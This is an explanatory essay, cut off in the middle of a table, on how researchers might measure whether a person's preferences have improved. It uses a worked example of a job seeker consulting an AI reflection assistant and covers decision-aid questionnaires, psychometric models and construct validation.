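# Can we measure whether someone's preferences have improved? Construct validity and triangulation

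## What is measured when a preference is called better?

Preference quality is how good a person's preference is, apart from whether the choice it leads to turns out well. Clinicians offer patients decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that set out the options for a treatment and invite patients to think about which benefits and harms matter most to them. Software developers now offer a broader kind of help, the reflection assistant, an AI system meant to help people work out what they want without choosing for them. People who offer either kind of help claim, at least implicitly, that it leads to better preferences. Researchers have no standard way to check that claim directly, but they have questionnaires and scoring rules that bear on it, most of them from medicine. These fall into five families: values-choice congruence, stability, regret, reasoning quality and experienced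 wellbeing.

Suppose Ruth, an accountant, has two job offers. A consultancy would pay her about a third more than the city's transport authority, but she would be away from home ten nights a month. The transport authority's office is a short bus ride away, and its staff leave at five. She leans towards the consultancy. She then spends forty minutes with a reflection assistant, which prompts her to describe an ordinary Tuesday in each job and explain why the salary matters to her. She learns no new facts about either employer, but by the end she prefers the transport authority, and she tells a friend that she finally knows what she wants. The question is what would show that her preference has improved as well as changed.

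### Preference, process and outcome

Her friend could mean several things by saying that Ruth chose well. One is that the decision process was good, because Ruth knew the terms of both offers, took her time, and wasn't pressured by anyone. Another is that the outcome is good, because a year later she likes her colleagues and sleeps properly. Neither settles whether the transport job was the better thing for Ruth to want on the evening she came to want it. A person can deliberate carefully and still end up wanting what her parents want for her, or barely think and still want the right thing.

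Outcomes are the easiest part of a decision to observe, but a sensible decision can turn out badly. In the psychological instrument that UBC Sauder's *Decision Outcome Inventory (DOI)* describes, people report whether they made certain decisions in the past ten years, such as renting a movie, and whether a particular bad result followed, such as returning it unwatched. Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues (2013), in *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, argue against judging medical decisions by their outcomes, because many are bets, and the fair way to evaluate a bet is by its odds. If a patient weighs up an operation sensibly and then suffers a rare complication, the complication is not evidence that she decided badly. Likewise, if the transport authority cuts Ruth's post in the spring, that will not be evidence that she decided badly.

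Instead of outcomes, the medical literature assesses the decision process and "decision quality", which is not quite the same as preference quality. Sepucha and colleagues set out the two parts of decision quality under the International Patient Decision Aid Standards, an agreed set of criteria for building and judging patient decision aids. These are how well informed the patient is and how closely her treatment matches her goals and her preferences among the options. Being informed here means answering factual questions correctly, while feeling informed is part of the decision process. The definition takes the patient's goals as given. Ruth's conversation changed how much she cared about pay and about her evenings, so checking her choice against her goals would not show whether her new goals are better than her old ones.

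*Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) uses "values" for whatever matters to a person that is relevant to a decision, and "preferences" for how desirable or acceptable an option is to them. In these terms, decision quality depends on how well a person's preferences fit their values, while preference quality also depends on whether the values themselves deserve the weight the person now gives them.

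### Why there is no answer key

In medicine, decisions like Ruth's are called preference-sensitive. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making* (Gonçalves, 2021) explains that in such decisions the evidence supports more than one reasonable option, and the best one depends on the patient's preferences, characteristics and circumstances. Its example is a young woman with cancer who must decide, soon after diagnosis, whether to freeze eggs or embryos before treatment starts.

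Preference-sensitive decisions have no ground truth, meaning an independently known correct answer against which a measure can be checked. A scan can be checked against a biopsy, but checking a preference-sensitive decision would require a universal standard, for instance that a longer life is always better than a more comfortable one. Sepucha and colleagues reject such standards because patients differ in how much length of life they would trade for quality of life, and some turn down chemotherapy for that reason. In Ruth's case, the standard would be a rule about how many evenings at home a given sum of money is worth, and she could reject any such rule without being mistaken.

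Facts and logic provide a partial standard for judging preferences. Ruth can be wrong about the consultancy's salary, and if one offer were worse on every point she cared about, wanting it would look like a mistake. A reflection assistant is meant to help with the questions that facts and logic leave open.

*International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)* (Stacey, Volk and colleagues, 2025) reports the consensus process behind the current edition of the standards, which involved 202 voters from 26 countries. One of the resulting criteria is evidence that informed patients who use a decision aid choose options that better fit what they care about most. This criterion is classed as "enhancing", meaning desirable but not essential. The essential criteria cover things like balance, funding and up-to-date evidence, so an aid can meet all of them without anyone having shown that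 it brings patients closer to what they value.

This definition can also apply outside hospitals. The Ottawa Decision Support Framework, a scheme for working out what help a person needs with a decision, covers both health and social decisions. In the *Ottawa Decision Support Framework (ODSF) Decisional Needs Coding Manual*, Hoefel, O'Connor and colleagues (2020) describe a good-quality decision as one that is informed and matches the features the person values most. That description also fits a decision about a job offer fairly easily.

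### The five families

The instruments come from four research fields. Researchers who test patient decision aids developed most of those below. Deliberation research, which studies how people's opinions change when they discuss a question together, contributes ways of judging the reasons they give. Psychologists of judgment have many questionnaires on how people make decisions; UBC Sauder's *Decision Approach & Competence Measures* lists scales for indecisiveness, for how far a person thinks through potential outcomes, and for decision competence. Human-computer interaction, the study of how people use software, adds users' ratings of a system and records of what they did with it.

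**Values-choice congruence** is the degree to which a choice matches the values the person states; medical papers often call it concordance. The researcher asks the person to rate what matters to them, for example "How important is it to you to be home in the evenings?" on a scale from 0 to 10, then records the option they choose and calculates the fit. Say Ruth gives evenings 4, pay 8 and interesting work 7 before the conversation, and 8, 6 and 7 after it. She also rates how well each job delivers these things, in the same order, giving the consultancy 3, 9 and 7 and the transport authority 9, 5 and 6. Multiplying and adding puts the consultancy ahead by 133 to 118 before the conversation, and the authority ahead by 144 to 127 after it. Witteman and colleagues class this sort of calculation as multicriteria decision analysis. Sepucha and colleagues found other methods, including two trials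 that counted the patients who received the treatment they had said they preferred, and two that used a regression model to see how far patients' values explained their choices. The best-known weakness of the measure is that the result depends on whose ratings are used and when they were given. Ruth's preference matches her current values both before and after the conversation, but her new preference doesn't match her old values.

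**Stability** is whether the preference lasts. The direct method is to ask the same question twice, for example "Which offer do you prefer?" on the evening of the conversation and again three weeks later. For a group, the score is the share of people who name the same option both times. Another method is to ask people to predict whether they will keep their preference. On the Decisional Conflict Scale, a questionnaire described in O'Connor's *User Manual* (1993), respondents rate the statement "I expect to stick with my decision" from strongly agree to strongly disagree. A prediction is weaker evidence than a second interview, but trials can collect it without having to find anyone again. A common objection to all these measures is that people can hold on to a poor preference for decades, out of habit or pride.

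**Regret**, as Gonçalves defines it, is distress or remorse that follows a decision when a person realises or imagines that choosing differently would have left them better off. The standard instrument is the Decision Regret Scale, which has five statements, including "I regret the choice that was made" and "The decision was a wise one", each rated from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). The scorer reverses the two negatively worded items, subtracts 1 from each answer, multiplies by 25 and takes the average, so that 0 means no regret and 100 the most. Suppose that after six months Ruth agrees that the decision was right and wise, disagrees that she regrets it, strongly disagrees that it did her harm, and neither agrees nor disagrees that she would make the same choice again. Her score is 25, but without the reversal it would be 55. This mistake is easy to make because the scoring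 instructions in PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions*, a catalogue entry that researchers can copy from, omit the reversal and also use a sum where an average is needed. Gonçalves adds that researchers have not agreed on a score that counts as serious regret, and that the studies she reviewed measured regret anywhere from shortly after the decision to 11.6 years later. The usual criticism of regret as a measure is that, in hindsight, a bad result can make a sound decision feel like a mistake.

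**Reasoning quality** covers what the person knew and how they thought. To measure knowledge, researchers count correct answers to factual questions. They might ask Ruth to mark as true or false the statement "The consultancy job involves ten nights away each month". To assess thinking, they either ask the person how they deliberated or have trained readers score a transcript, for example on whether Ruth gave reasons and considered the drawbacks of the job she favoured. The transcript method is rare in medicine. Of the 86 decision aid trials that Sepucha and colleagues examined, one coded recordings of consultations. A persistent worry is that such scores reward people who are good at putting reasons into words, whether or not those reasons influenced the choice. Witteman and colleagues go further and say that help with clarifying values need not always aim at a fully rational choice.

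**Experienced wellbeing** is how life feels to the person while they are living it. A researcher could message Ruth at random moments during a fortnight in the new job, ask "How do you feel right now, from 0 to 10?" and average her answers, or have her rate her satisfaction with life as a whole once at the end. Decision aid trials seldom measure anything like this. Trenaman, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Improving?*, catalogued 273 decision-related measures from 49 trials, and the nearest common category was depression or anxiety, with 14 measures. The main difficulty is that a kind manager or a wet winter can affect the score as much as the preference does, and nobody can sample Ruth's mood in the job she turned down.

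### Two instruments that cut across the families

The most widely used questionnaire in the field, the Decisional Conflict Scale, fits none of the five neatly. Its sixteen statements cover how uncertain, informed, supported and clear about their values people feel. Answers run from 0 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). The scorer averages them and multiplies by 25, so 0 means no conflict and 100 means extreme conflict. If Ruth agrees with twelve statements and neither agrees nor disagrees with the other four, she scores about 31. O'Connor associates scores below 25 with going ahead with a decision and scores above 37.5 with delay, so Ruth's score falls between the two. Four of the sixteen items form an "effective decision" subscale. They state that the choice was informed, that it shows what is important to the respondent, that the respondent expects to stick with it, and that the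 respondent is satisfied with it. O'Connor labels the two ends of this subscale "good decision" and "bad decision", which is bold because every item records only the respondent's own impression.

The Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, which sorts people into informed and uninformed, is meant to be less subjective. In the German trial *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?*, a woman made an informed choice if she had adequate knowledge and either liked the idea of screening and took part, or disliked it and stayed away. *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, a Dutch study of pregnant women, set the threshold for good knowledge at four correct answers out of six, and derived attitude from pairs of adjectives such as "frightening" and "not frightening". Under that threshold, one more wrong answer can move a woman from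 informed to uninformed even if her choice and her feelings about it stay the same. The Dutch version also includes deliberation as a dimension. A review of such instruments, *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, lists the lack of this dimension in the original measure among its criticisms, along with the varying cut-offs. Sepucha and colleagues found that some trials using the measure replaced the comparison of attitude and behaviour with a low "unclear values" score and the ability to name a preferred treatment, a test Ruth would pass because she is sure.

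Of the 86 trials that Sepucha and colleagues examined, 47 used the Decisional Conflict Scale and 13 reported on agreement between values and choice. Of the 49 later trials that Trenaman and colleagues reviewed, 12 (24%) measured that agreement. The field therefore has more evidence on how people feel about deciding than on whether their choices fit their values. One can improve without the other, as in the trial reported in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024), where agreement between values and choice rose but decisional conflict did not fall.

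### Reliability and correlation

Preference quality is a construct, an attribute that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from several indicators. Anxiety is a more familiar example. Psychologists cannot measure it the way a thermometer measures temperature, so they combine reports of worry, poor sleep and a racing heart, and argue that these reflect a single underlying attribute.

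A score can serve as an indicator only if it is reasonably reliable, meaning it stays much the same when nothing relevant has changed. Researchers check this by giving a questionnaire twice (test-retest reliability), by seeing whether its items rise and fall together (internal consistency, usually reported as Cronbach's alpha, where values near 1 are high), or by comparing two raters' scores for the same transcript. O'Connor reports respectable figures for the Decisional Conflict Scale, above 0.78 for both test-retest reliability and internal consistency. A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. For example, if Ruth has misread the salary in the consultancy's offer, she can give the same mistaken answer every time.

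Retests of preferences are hard to interpret. If Ruth names the transport authority in March and the consultancy in April, the question may be poor or she may have changed her mind, and a researcher can't tell which from the two answers alone. The same answers could count as evidence against the instrument or against the preference.

Trenaman and colleagues found reliability information for only 23% of the 109 measures of process, knowledge or concordance in their 49 trials. Only one of the 12 concordance measures had any, and seven did not cite an existing measure. They also warn against treating reliability as a permanent feature of a questionnaire, since it belongs to the data from a particular group in a particular setting. Reliability figures from women deciding about breast cancer treatment may therefore not hold for accountants choosing employers.

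Researchers use the correlation coefficient, *r*, to see whether two measures go together. It runs from −1 to 1. At 1, people's scores on the two measures lie exactly on a rising straight line; at −1, the line falls; at 0, there is no straight-line relation. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for. Trenaman and colleagues quote a trial in which patients' knowledge about an enlarged prostate correlated with education at 0.23. Its investigators fairly called this modest, since education accounts for about 5% of the variation in knowledge. The Decision Outcome Inventory correlates at 0.13 with a standard test of abstract reasoning, so each accounts for under 2% of the variation in the other. Both correlations are statistically significant, which means only that results like these would be unlikely if the true correlation were exactly zero.

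The sign of a correlation between these measures depends on which way each scale runs. High scores are bad on both the Decisional Conflict Scale and the Decision Regret Scale, so a positive correlation between them means that more conflict goes with more regret. Unreliable measures also weaken correlations. In classical test theory, the highest correlation to expect between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the maximum is about 0.63, even if both measure the same attribute. A weak correlation between congruence and regret, for example, may therefore mean that the two measures capture different things or only that one of them is noisy.

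## Is "better preferences" one measurable thing?

A weak correlation between congruence and regret is a problem only if the two measures should agree, which depends on what preference quality is. It might be one attribute of a person that affects all five families of measures, as an infection causes both a fever and a sore throat. Or it might be a total that researchers calculate from parts they choose, like a city's score in a ranking of places to live. Psychometricians have a model for each possibility, and the same correlations can lead to opposite conclusions depending on which model is right.

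### One attribute or a total of parts

Under the common-cause model, one underlying attribute produces all the scores. For each measure:

score = loading × attribute + error

Here the attribute would be preference quality. The loading is how much the score rises when the attribute rises by one unit, and the error is everything else that affects the score, such as a misread question or a bad night's sleep. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden) uses dominance as an example. Dominant people tend to agree with statements like "I would make a good military leader", and under this model they agree because they are dominant.

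Researchers can test the equation by checking how the measures correlate. If they rescale the attribute and all the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are independent of one another and of the attribute, the correlation between any two measures is the product of their loadings. For example, if congruence has a loading of 0.8 and stability 0.6, the two correlate at 0.48. Among people with exactly the same preference quality, the two measures wouldn't correlate at all, because the attribute is the only thing they share.

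A low correlation is therefore a problem under this model, and with more measures a researcher can often tell whether noise or a second attribute causes it. A noisy measure correlates weakly with all the others, while separate attributes produce clusters of correlated measures. Suppose congruence and reasoning quality correlate at 0.5, as do wellbeing and regret (reversed so that a high score is good), but every correlation between the two pairs is only 0.05. No set of loadings can produce these numbers. Under the model, multiplying the two high correlations should give the same result as multiplying the congruence–regret and reasoning–wellbeing correlations, because both results equal the product of all four loadings. The first is 0.25 and the second is 0.0025.

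The index model turns the arrow around, so that the components make up the construct:

index = weight₁ × component₁ + weight₂ × component₂ + …

Socioeconomic status is the usual example of a construct made up of its components, such as income, education and neighbourhood. Borsboom and colleagues point out that a pay rise changes a person's socioeconomic status, and not the other way round. A researcher could define preference quality in the same way, as 50% knowledge, 30% congruence and 20% stability. If Ruth scored 80, 60 and 50 on these, her index would be 68. The researcher chooses the weights, and different weights can change which of two people scores higher.

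Under the index model, a low correlation between components is harmless. A plumber can earn more than a lecturer with three degrees, but that doesn't make income or education a faulty part of socioeconomic status. If the components correlated perfectly, the researcher could drop all but one. An index can still go wrong, for instance by leaving out something that belongs in it, but the correlations among its components won't reveal the omission.

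### Is decision quality an index?

Kaltoft, Nielsen and Dowie (2018), in *The Evaluation of Decision Support Tools Requires a Measure of Decision Quality*, argue that decision quality is an index, made up of the items used to measure it, but that researchers have been validating it as if it were a common cause of those items. They compare it with health-related quality of life. Pain and difficulty walking make a person's quality of life worse, but a low quality of life doesn't cause the pain. Likewise, they think knowing the options and having support are parts of a good decision, not effects of an underlying "decision quality". They quote COSMIN, a group that sets criteria for judging health questionnaires, which accepts that the items of an index need not correlate and that internal consistency is then irrelevant. If they are right, the acceptable internal consistency of the Decisional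 Conflict Scale is not evidence that it measures decision quality.

Kaltoft and colleagues also argue that if decision quality is a weighted total, the person making the decision should choose the weights. Dowie and Kaltoft's *Decision Quality Is a Preference-Sensitive Formative Concept* compares two instruments to show how much the results depend on such choices.

Karen Sepucha and others developed the Decision Quality Instruments, which come in versions for particular conditions. The one for breast cancer surgery has 15 factual questions and 8 about the patient's goals and concerns. Researchers use a regression model to predict from each woman's goals how likely she was to have surgery. Her treatment counts as matching her goals if the prediction was above 50% and she had the operation, or if it was 50% or lower and she didn't. A match means roughly that she did what women with her goals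 tend to do. The scores describe groups of patients and are available only months after the decision.

MyDecisionQuality measures the quality of one person's decision straight after it is made. Respondents rate the decision on eight criteria, including how well they understood the options and how much control they had, and then state how much each criterion matters to them. The score is the sum of the ratings, weighted by importance. The instrument has no knowledge test and deliberately excludes how things turned out. Ruth could get a high score on the evening of her conversation and fail a factual quiz about the two contracts the next morning. Dowie and Kaltoft wouldn't call either result mistaken, because they hold that the two instruments measure different constructs that share a name and that evaluators should choose between them.

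This position is consistent, but it is very convenient for anyone with a product to evaluate. Both researchers helped to develop MyDecisionQuality (MDQ), and Kaltoft and colleagues note that nobody has put it through the usual psychometric tests, which they consider inappropriate for an index. They also write that it measures "the construct of decision quality that MDQ measures". If that's all it measures, its scores can't be wrong about decision quality. On this view, the developers of a reflection assistant could pick the index on which their assistant does best, and critics could object only that they prefer another index.

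*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) had already set out the realist answer, though not in reply to this argument. It holds that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this definition, an index can be a useful summary, for example for predicting health from income and education, but calling it a valid measure of something further would require an argument that the further thing exists. Their earlier paper explains why they require the attribute to exist. If the attribute is only whatever a particular test yields, then every test has its own attribute, and one test can never measure the same thing better than another. A tester also can't be wrong about where a person stands, because the person has no true position apart from the score. Researchers who worry that a score is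 too high or too low already assume that there is something for it to match.

The hard part of the realist answer is still to show that preference quality exists, and a good statistical fit can't show that. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration in which people tossed coins and the researcher treated each toss as an answer to a test question. The results perfectly fit the Rasch model, a standard one-attribute model, although no ability to toss heads exists. *Formative and Reflective Models* similarly argues that a model of associations fits equally well whether the attribute causes the indicators (a common cause) or the indicators make up the attribute (an index). So high correlations can't establish a single common cause, though low ones like the 0.05s above can count against it.

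The claim made for a reflection assistant is about change within a person, but the standard common-cause model explains differences between people. Borsboom and colleagues argue that the model has almost no implications for what happens inside any one person. Across a thousand job-seekers, those with higher congruence might have less regret, yet a conversation that raised Ruth's congruence might leave her regret unchanged.

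The measures may also affect one another directly, which is one of several alternatives that Rigdon, Preacher and colleagues (2011) list. Feeling sure might make Ruth stick with her choice, and sticking with it might give her fewer occasions to wonder about the other job. Her certainty, stability and low regret would then occur together without preference quality causing them. *Constructed Measures and Causal Inference* argues that real data will often violate the implications of both the common-cause model and the index model.

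### Four accounts of a better preference

Realists have to say which attribute they mean, and people who build an index have to say what belongs in it. Both need an account of what makes one preference better than another. Four such accounts are in use, and each treats a different measure as central.

Some philosophers hold that a preference is better if it would survive full information. Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would persist through repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts and to good logic, a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. Peter Railton instead defined a person's good as what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of them would want them to want in their actual position. The difference matters because information changes what people want. A fully informed Ruth would no longer be curious about consultancy work, but she might still want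 the actual Ruth to satisfy her curiosity.

The measure closest to this account is a knowledge test, though it covers only the facts that somebody thought to include. Giving people more information and seeing whether they change their minds would be a more direct check. Ruth's case is harder because she learned nothing new about either employer. However, Brandt requires the facts to be vivid as well as known. She knew that the consultancy meant ten nights away a month, but perhaps she hadn't pictured one until the assistant prompted her to describe an ordinary Tuesday.

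*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) includes a weaker, related idea in its mathematical framework for AI systems that influence what people want. The framework requires that the expected error in beliefs that feed into preferences not grow from one step of the interaction to the next. This covers factual errors but not moral disagreement. Kanwal and Tran mention their earlier research, in which students' educational preferences rested partly on mistaken folk theories and changed once the mistakes were corrected. The requirement is a low standard for improvement, because an assistant that told Ruth nothing would meet it.

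Others consider a preference better if it came from a sound process. Elwyn and Miron‐Shatz (2009), in *Deliberation before determination*, object to defining a good decision by its outcome or by what the person must know. They consider it an untested assumption that people need a fixed amount of knowledge to deliberate well. They judge a decision by the deliberation that comes before it. *(Re)Conceptualising ‘good’ proxy decision-making for research* applies this idea to people who decide on someone else's behalf. It describes deliberation as using information to imagine what-if scenarios, construct preferences and forecast one's own feelings.

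This makes the half of reasoning quality that concerns thinking the central measure. An evaluator can apply it on the day and needs no view about which job is better for Ruth. Its weak point is forecasting, because someone can follow every step of a sound process and still rely on a wrong forecast. *Are patient decision aids effective?* (Shaffer and Hulsey, 2009) reviews evidence that people predict their feelings badly, largely because they underestimate how far they will adapt. In one study it cites, people without a chronic illness underestimated the quality of life of patients with chronic conditions, including people on dialysis.

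On a third account, the better preference is the one the person later endorses. Kanwal and Tran formalise this as "reflective endorsement". They take the whole course of the interaction, including how the person's preferences and beliefs changed, and ask how dissatisfied the person would be with it by the light of the preferences they hold at the end:

dissatisfaction (whole course, judged by final preferences) < tolerance

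Dissatisfaction is high if the person, looking back, would prefer some revision that was readily available. Regret is the central measure here, followed by stability. The account is appealing for reflection assistants because it relies on Ruth's own judgment rather than someone else's idea of a good life.

The interaction helped shape the person who now judges its results. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people who have made a choice come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. People who consult a reflection assistant probably have such preferences, so Ruth might have ended up endorsing whichever job she took. Kanwal and Tran respond with a separate constraint, "bounded influence", which caps how far and how fast a system may move a person's preferences away from where they would have gone under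 some baseline, such as no intervention or, in education, a human tutor. But the cap would still allow a small change for the worse.

A stricter rule would be to accept a change only if every version of the person approves. Kanwal and Tran discuss such a rule from Carroll and colleagues, under which an AI system's behaviour must be at least as good as doing nothing according to all the preferences the person might have. They expect it to recommend doing nothing in many real cases, and it would do so in Ruth's. Her ratings favoured the consultancy before the conversation and the transport authority afterwards, so neither job passes under both sets of ratings.

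The last account is that a better preference serves the person's good, whatever they think about it. Hedonists hold that a person's good is pleasant experience. If Ruth's life would feel better at the transport authority, then a preference for working there is the better one, even if she never comes round to it. Others list several goods, such as health, friendship and achievement, that benefit people whether or not they care about them. Supporters of these views point to cases that the other measures miss. A woman who has never seen anyone like her promoted may have stopped wanting promotion, yet her choices match her stated values, she doesn't waver, and she has no regrets. Kanwal and Tran note that feminist and critical race scholars refuse to take preferences at face value when inequality has shaped them.

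Experienced wellbeing is the central measure here, along with health and whatever else is on the list. The drawback is that someone other than Ruth decides what belongs on the list, and an assistant built on it would have a reason to steer her, which a reflection assistant is not supposed to do.

A researcher's account of what makes a preference better also determines which measures should correlate. If a better preference is one the person will endorse, lower regret should go with greater stability, because both are effects of endorsement, but wellbeing may not correlate with either. A researcher who thinks all four things matter is proposing an index and should state the weights.

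### Coherence and correspondence

Psychologists of judgment have had a related dispute for decades. In 1996 Kenneth Hammond divided their field by the standard researchers used to evaluate judgments. A correspondence standard compares a judgment with the facts, while a coherence standard checks whether it is consistent with the rules of logic or probability, or with the person's other judgments. Shaffer and Hulsey use this division to explain why researchers disagreed about whether patient decision aids work.

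Shaffer and Hulsey give the example of a man with early prostate cancer, who can have the prostate removed or wait and see. The operation prevents the cancer from spreading in a small proportion of men and causes impotence and incontinence in a large proportion. If he waits because he dreads incontinence more than a slightly higher risk of spread, his decision is coherent. A correspondence researcher would ask whether men who used the decision aid lived longer, functioned better or had a better quality of life. So values-choice congruence is a coherence measure and wellbeing is a correspondence measure. Shaffer and Hulsey add that regret, decisional conflict and sticking with a treatment measure neither coherence nor correspondence, and are "at best" indicators of good judgment.

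The two standards have given different results. The reviews that Shaffer and Hulsey cite found that people who used decision aids made choices more consistent with their values. But of 35 trials in a 2003 review by the Cochrane Collaboration, which compiles evidence on medical treatments, only seven measured health outcomes, and five of those found no significant difference.

Seven trials are few, and there is reason to expect no difference even from an aid that works. Suppose it helps one man accept a greater risk of dying in return for staying continent, and helps another make the opposite trade. Both get what they want, but average survival and average continence stay the same. A correspondence measure can show that an aid harms people across the board, but it is poor at detecting a better fit between individuals and the options they choose.

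Researchers who judge decisions by their results also have to keep those results from biasing their view of the decision. In a 1988 study by Baron and Hershey, participants rated the same kind of decision, and the person who made it, more favourably when the outcome was good. Concerns like this pushed the field towards judging decisions by their coherence. By 2006, a symposium on decision-aid standards had defined a good decision in terms of information and values, and the health measures largely dropped out.

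Coherence alone is a weak standard. A patient's choice may fit a mistaken forecast, like those about life on dialysis, and patients can also become consistent by adjusting their ratings to suit a choice they have already made. Shaffer and Hulsey therefore recommend that every trial of a decision aid measure both congruence and health outcomes. They treat the two as complementary and don't expect them to agree, which amounts to denying that they share a single cause.

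### If people construct their preferences

A congruence score assumes that people already have values for their choices to match. Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and others have argued since the 1970s that people often don't, and instead construct a preference when someone asks for one. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's best-known experiments, people compared a bet with a high chance of a small prize and a bet with a low chance of a large one. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. A stored ranking should give the same order both times. People also look more favourably on a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even when the outcomes are the same.

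The objection to measuring preference quality is that, if the question helps to make the answer, a values questionnaire creates part of what it is supposed to detect, and so does a reflection assistant. Ruth's conversation began with an ordinary Tuesday. If it had begun with what she could do with a third more pay, she might have finished just as sure of the other job. Shaffer and Hulsey make the same point about exercises in decision aids, which may determine patients' preferences instead of discovering them. The objection is also awkward for realists, who need an attribute that exists before anyone measures it.

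John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade accepted that people construct preferences but held that those preferences can still be assessed. They likened eliciting preferences to architecture, "building a set of values", where others had likened it to archaeology, "uncovering existing values". *Treatment costs and priority setting in health care* contains both phrases, and its discussion groups seem to support their view. At the start, some participants refused to consider the cost of treatments and others looked for ways to avoid the hard choices. After discussion, most came to see those positions as utopian and accepted that cost had to be considered. The participants had no finished view on rationing to uncover, but some ways of forming one are sloppier than others. Payne, Bettman and Schkade proposed a set of standards for constructing preferences, similar to a building code.

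This reply still leaves something to measure, namely how well someone constructed the preference, which leads back to the process account. It also suggests a test that doesn't depend on a prior preference. A researcher can present the same decision in different ways, for instance by leading with pay and then with evenings, and see whether people settle on the same option. Ruth's preference would have to hold up across wordings as well as across weeks. A preference that changes with the wording is poorly constructed, but one that stays the same may only be rigid, and even a well-constructed preference may not be worth having.

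### Measuring only the failures

Sceptics conclude that nobody can measure overall preference quality, and that researchers should check for specific failures instead of computing a total. Kaltoft and colleagues share some of this scepticism, comparing the search for an objective definition of decision quality to "hunting a mythical creature", but they conclude that each decision-maker should have a personal index. Under the sceptics' approach, researchers can ask whether Ruth made a mistake of fact or logic, whether she would have decided differently if the assistant had asked its questions in another order, and whether it pushed her. Each of these questions has something like an answer. Kanwal and Tran's constraints are similar, since most of them limit one kind of damage, but Kanwal and Tran also assume an unobservable wellbeing that the system should try to raise.

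This is the most defensible position on the evidence so far, but it limits what a sceptic can report. If Ruth would have passed every check before her conversation as well as after it, the sceptic can report that the assistant did no detectable harm, but not that it produced the improvement its developers claimed.

A list of failures also depends on values, because people disagree over what counts as a failure. The Decisional Conflict Scale includes three statements about uncertainty, such as "I feel sure about what to choose", and a patient who disagrees gets a worse score. Kaltoft and colleagues object that a patient is right to feel unsure when two treatments are equally good for them. In 20 trials that reported every subscale, uncertainty was the worst of the five scores in 18 of the groups that used a decision aid and in 12 of the groups with usual care. In five trials the aid group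 was more uncertain than the comparison group, and in three of those five it also felt better informed. Kaltoft and colleagues suggest that these aids may have improved decisions by making patients less sure. Misra-Hebert and Kattan, arguing the other side from the same data, regard conflict as a temporary state that should eventually give way to certainty.

Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, find the same problem in research on wellbeing. To validate a questionnaire, psychologists check, among other things, that its scores correlate with what they should and not with what they shouldn't. Alexandrova and Haybron think this is sound in principle, but they argue that in practice it is "theory avoidant", because researchers rely on statistics and skip the question of what wellbeing is. As a result, researchers make judgments about what matters in a life without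 stating them.

Researchers can measure wellbeing by asking people to evaluate their lives or by asking how they feel. Life evaluations correlate more strongly with income and other material conditions, and some researchers have preferred them for that reason. Measures of feeling correlate more strongly with whether people had friends to count on, learned something or were treated with respect the day before. Both sets of correlations look plausible, so both measures pass this check of validity. Choosing the measure that correlates more strongly with income makes sense only if wellbeing ought to follow income closely, and no correlation can establish that.

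Their other case is a popular mood questionnaire, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule. Its developers cut a long list of English mood words to 20 using factor analysis, a technique that finds groups of items whose scores rise and fall together. The final list includes "alert" and "attentive" but leaves out joy, sadness, anxiety and tranquillity, which most people would think matter more to a happy life. The developers chose to let a statistical procedure select the words, so the selection is less neutral than it looks.

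Much the same criticism applies to measures of preference quality. Suppose one scale gives higher scores to people who stay in the job they chose, and another to people who feel free to leave it. A validation study could find sensible correlations for both, but anyone who prefers the first scale has decided that a good preference is one that lasts. Alexandrova and Haybron propose an added requirement, normative validity, under which a measure must respect what is important about the thing measured. They want researchers to discuss it at least briefly whenever they validate a scale. They admit that philosophers disagree about, for instance, how much life satisfaction matters to wellbeing. A paragraph in a validation paper won't resolve such disagreements, but readers would at least know which account of a good preference they must accept for the score to be meaningful.

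## How can a measure be validated when there is no right answer to check it against?

Once researchers state which account of a good preference they rely on, they can test a measure against its predictions. Psychologists developed this method in the 1950s for traits such as anxiety, which also have no right answer to check a measure against.

### A network of predictions

An employer can check a block-moving test by comparing people's scores with how well they later do their jobs, even if moving blocks doesn't matter in itself. A teacher can check a spelling test by asking whether its words are a fair sample of the words pupils should know. Neither check works for a test of anxiety, because no later event or list of items settles how anxious someone is. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained how to validate a test in such cases. Cronbach and Meehl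 had both served on the American Psychological Association committee that introduced the term "construct validity".

Their example is an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure anxiety, or it might measure how much students care about their marks. So the researcher collects more results. X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Psychiatric patients with anxiety score higher on average than patients with depression, who score higher than people with no diagnosis. X barely correlates with social class or career aims, which counts against the idea that it measures ambition. No single result is decisive, but together they fit anxiety better than the obvious alternatives.

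Cronbach and Meehl call the set of laws that connects a construct to other things its nomological network. For example, some laws might connect anxiety to another construct, such as depression, and others might connect it to something observable, such as sweating. A construct is scientifically admissible only if at least some of the laws in its network involve observable things. A researcher who can't say how people with more of an attribute would differ from people with less hasn't yet proposed a construct.

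The table below shows a possible small network for preference quality. It assumes the process account, under which a preference is better if an informed person has thought it through without pressure.

| What a researcher measures alongside preference quality | Predicted correlation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a factual quiz about the options | Positive | The account requires people to be informed |
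| Choosing the same option when the options come in a different order | Positive | A well-constructed preference shouldn't depend on the order |
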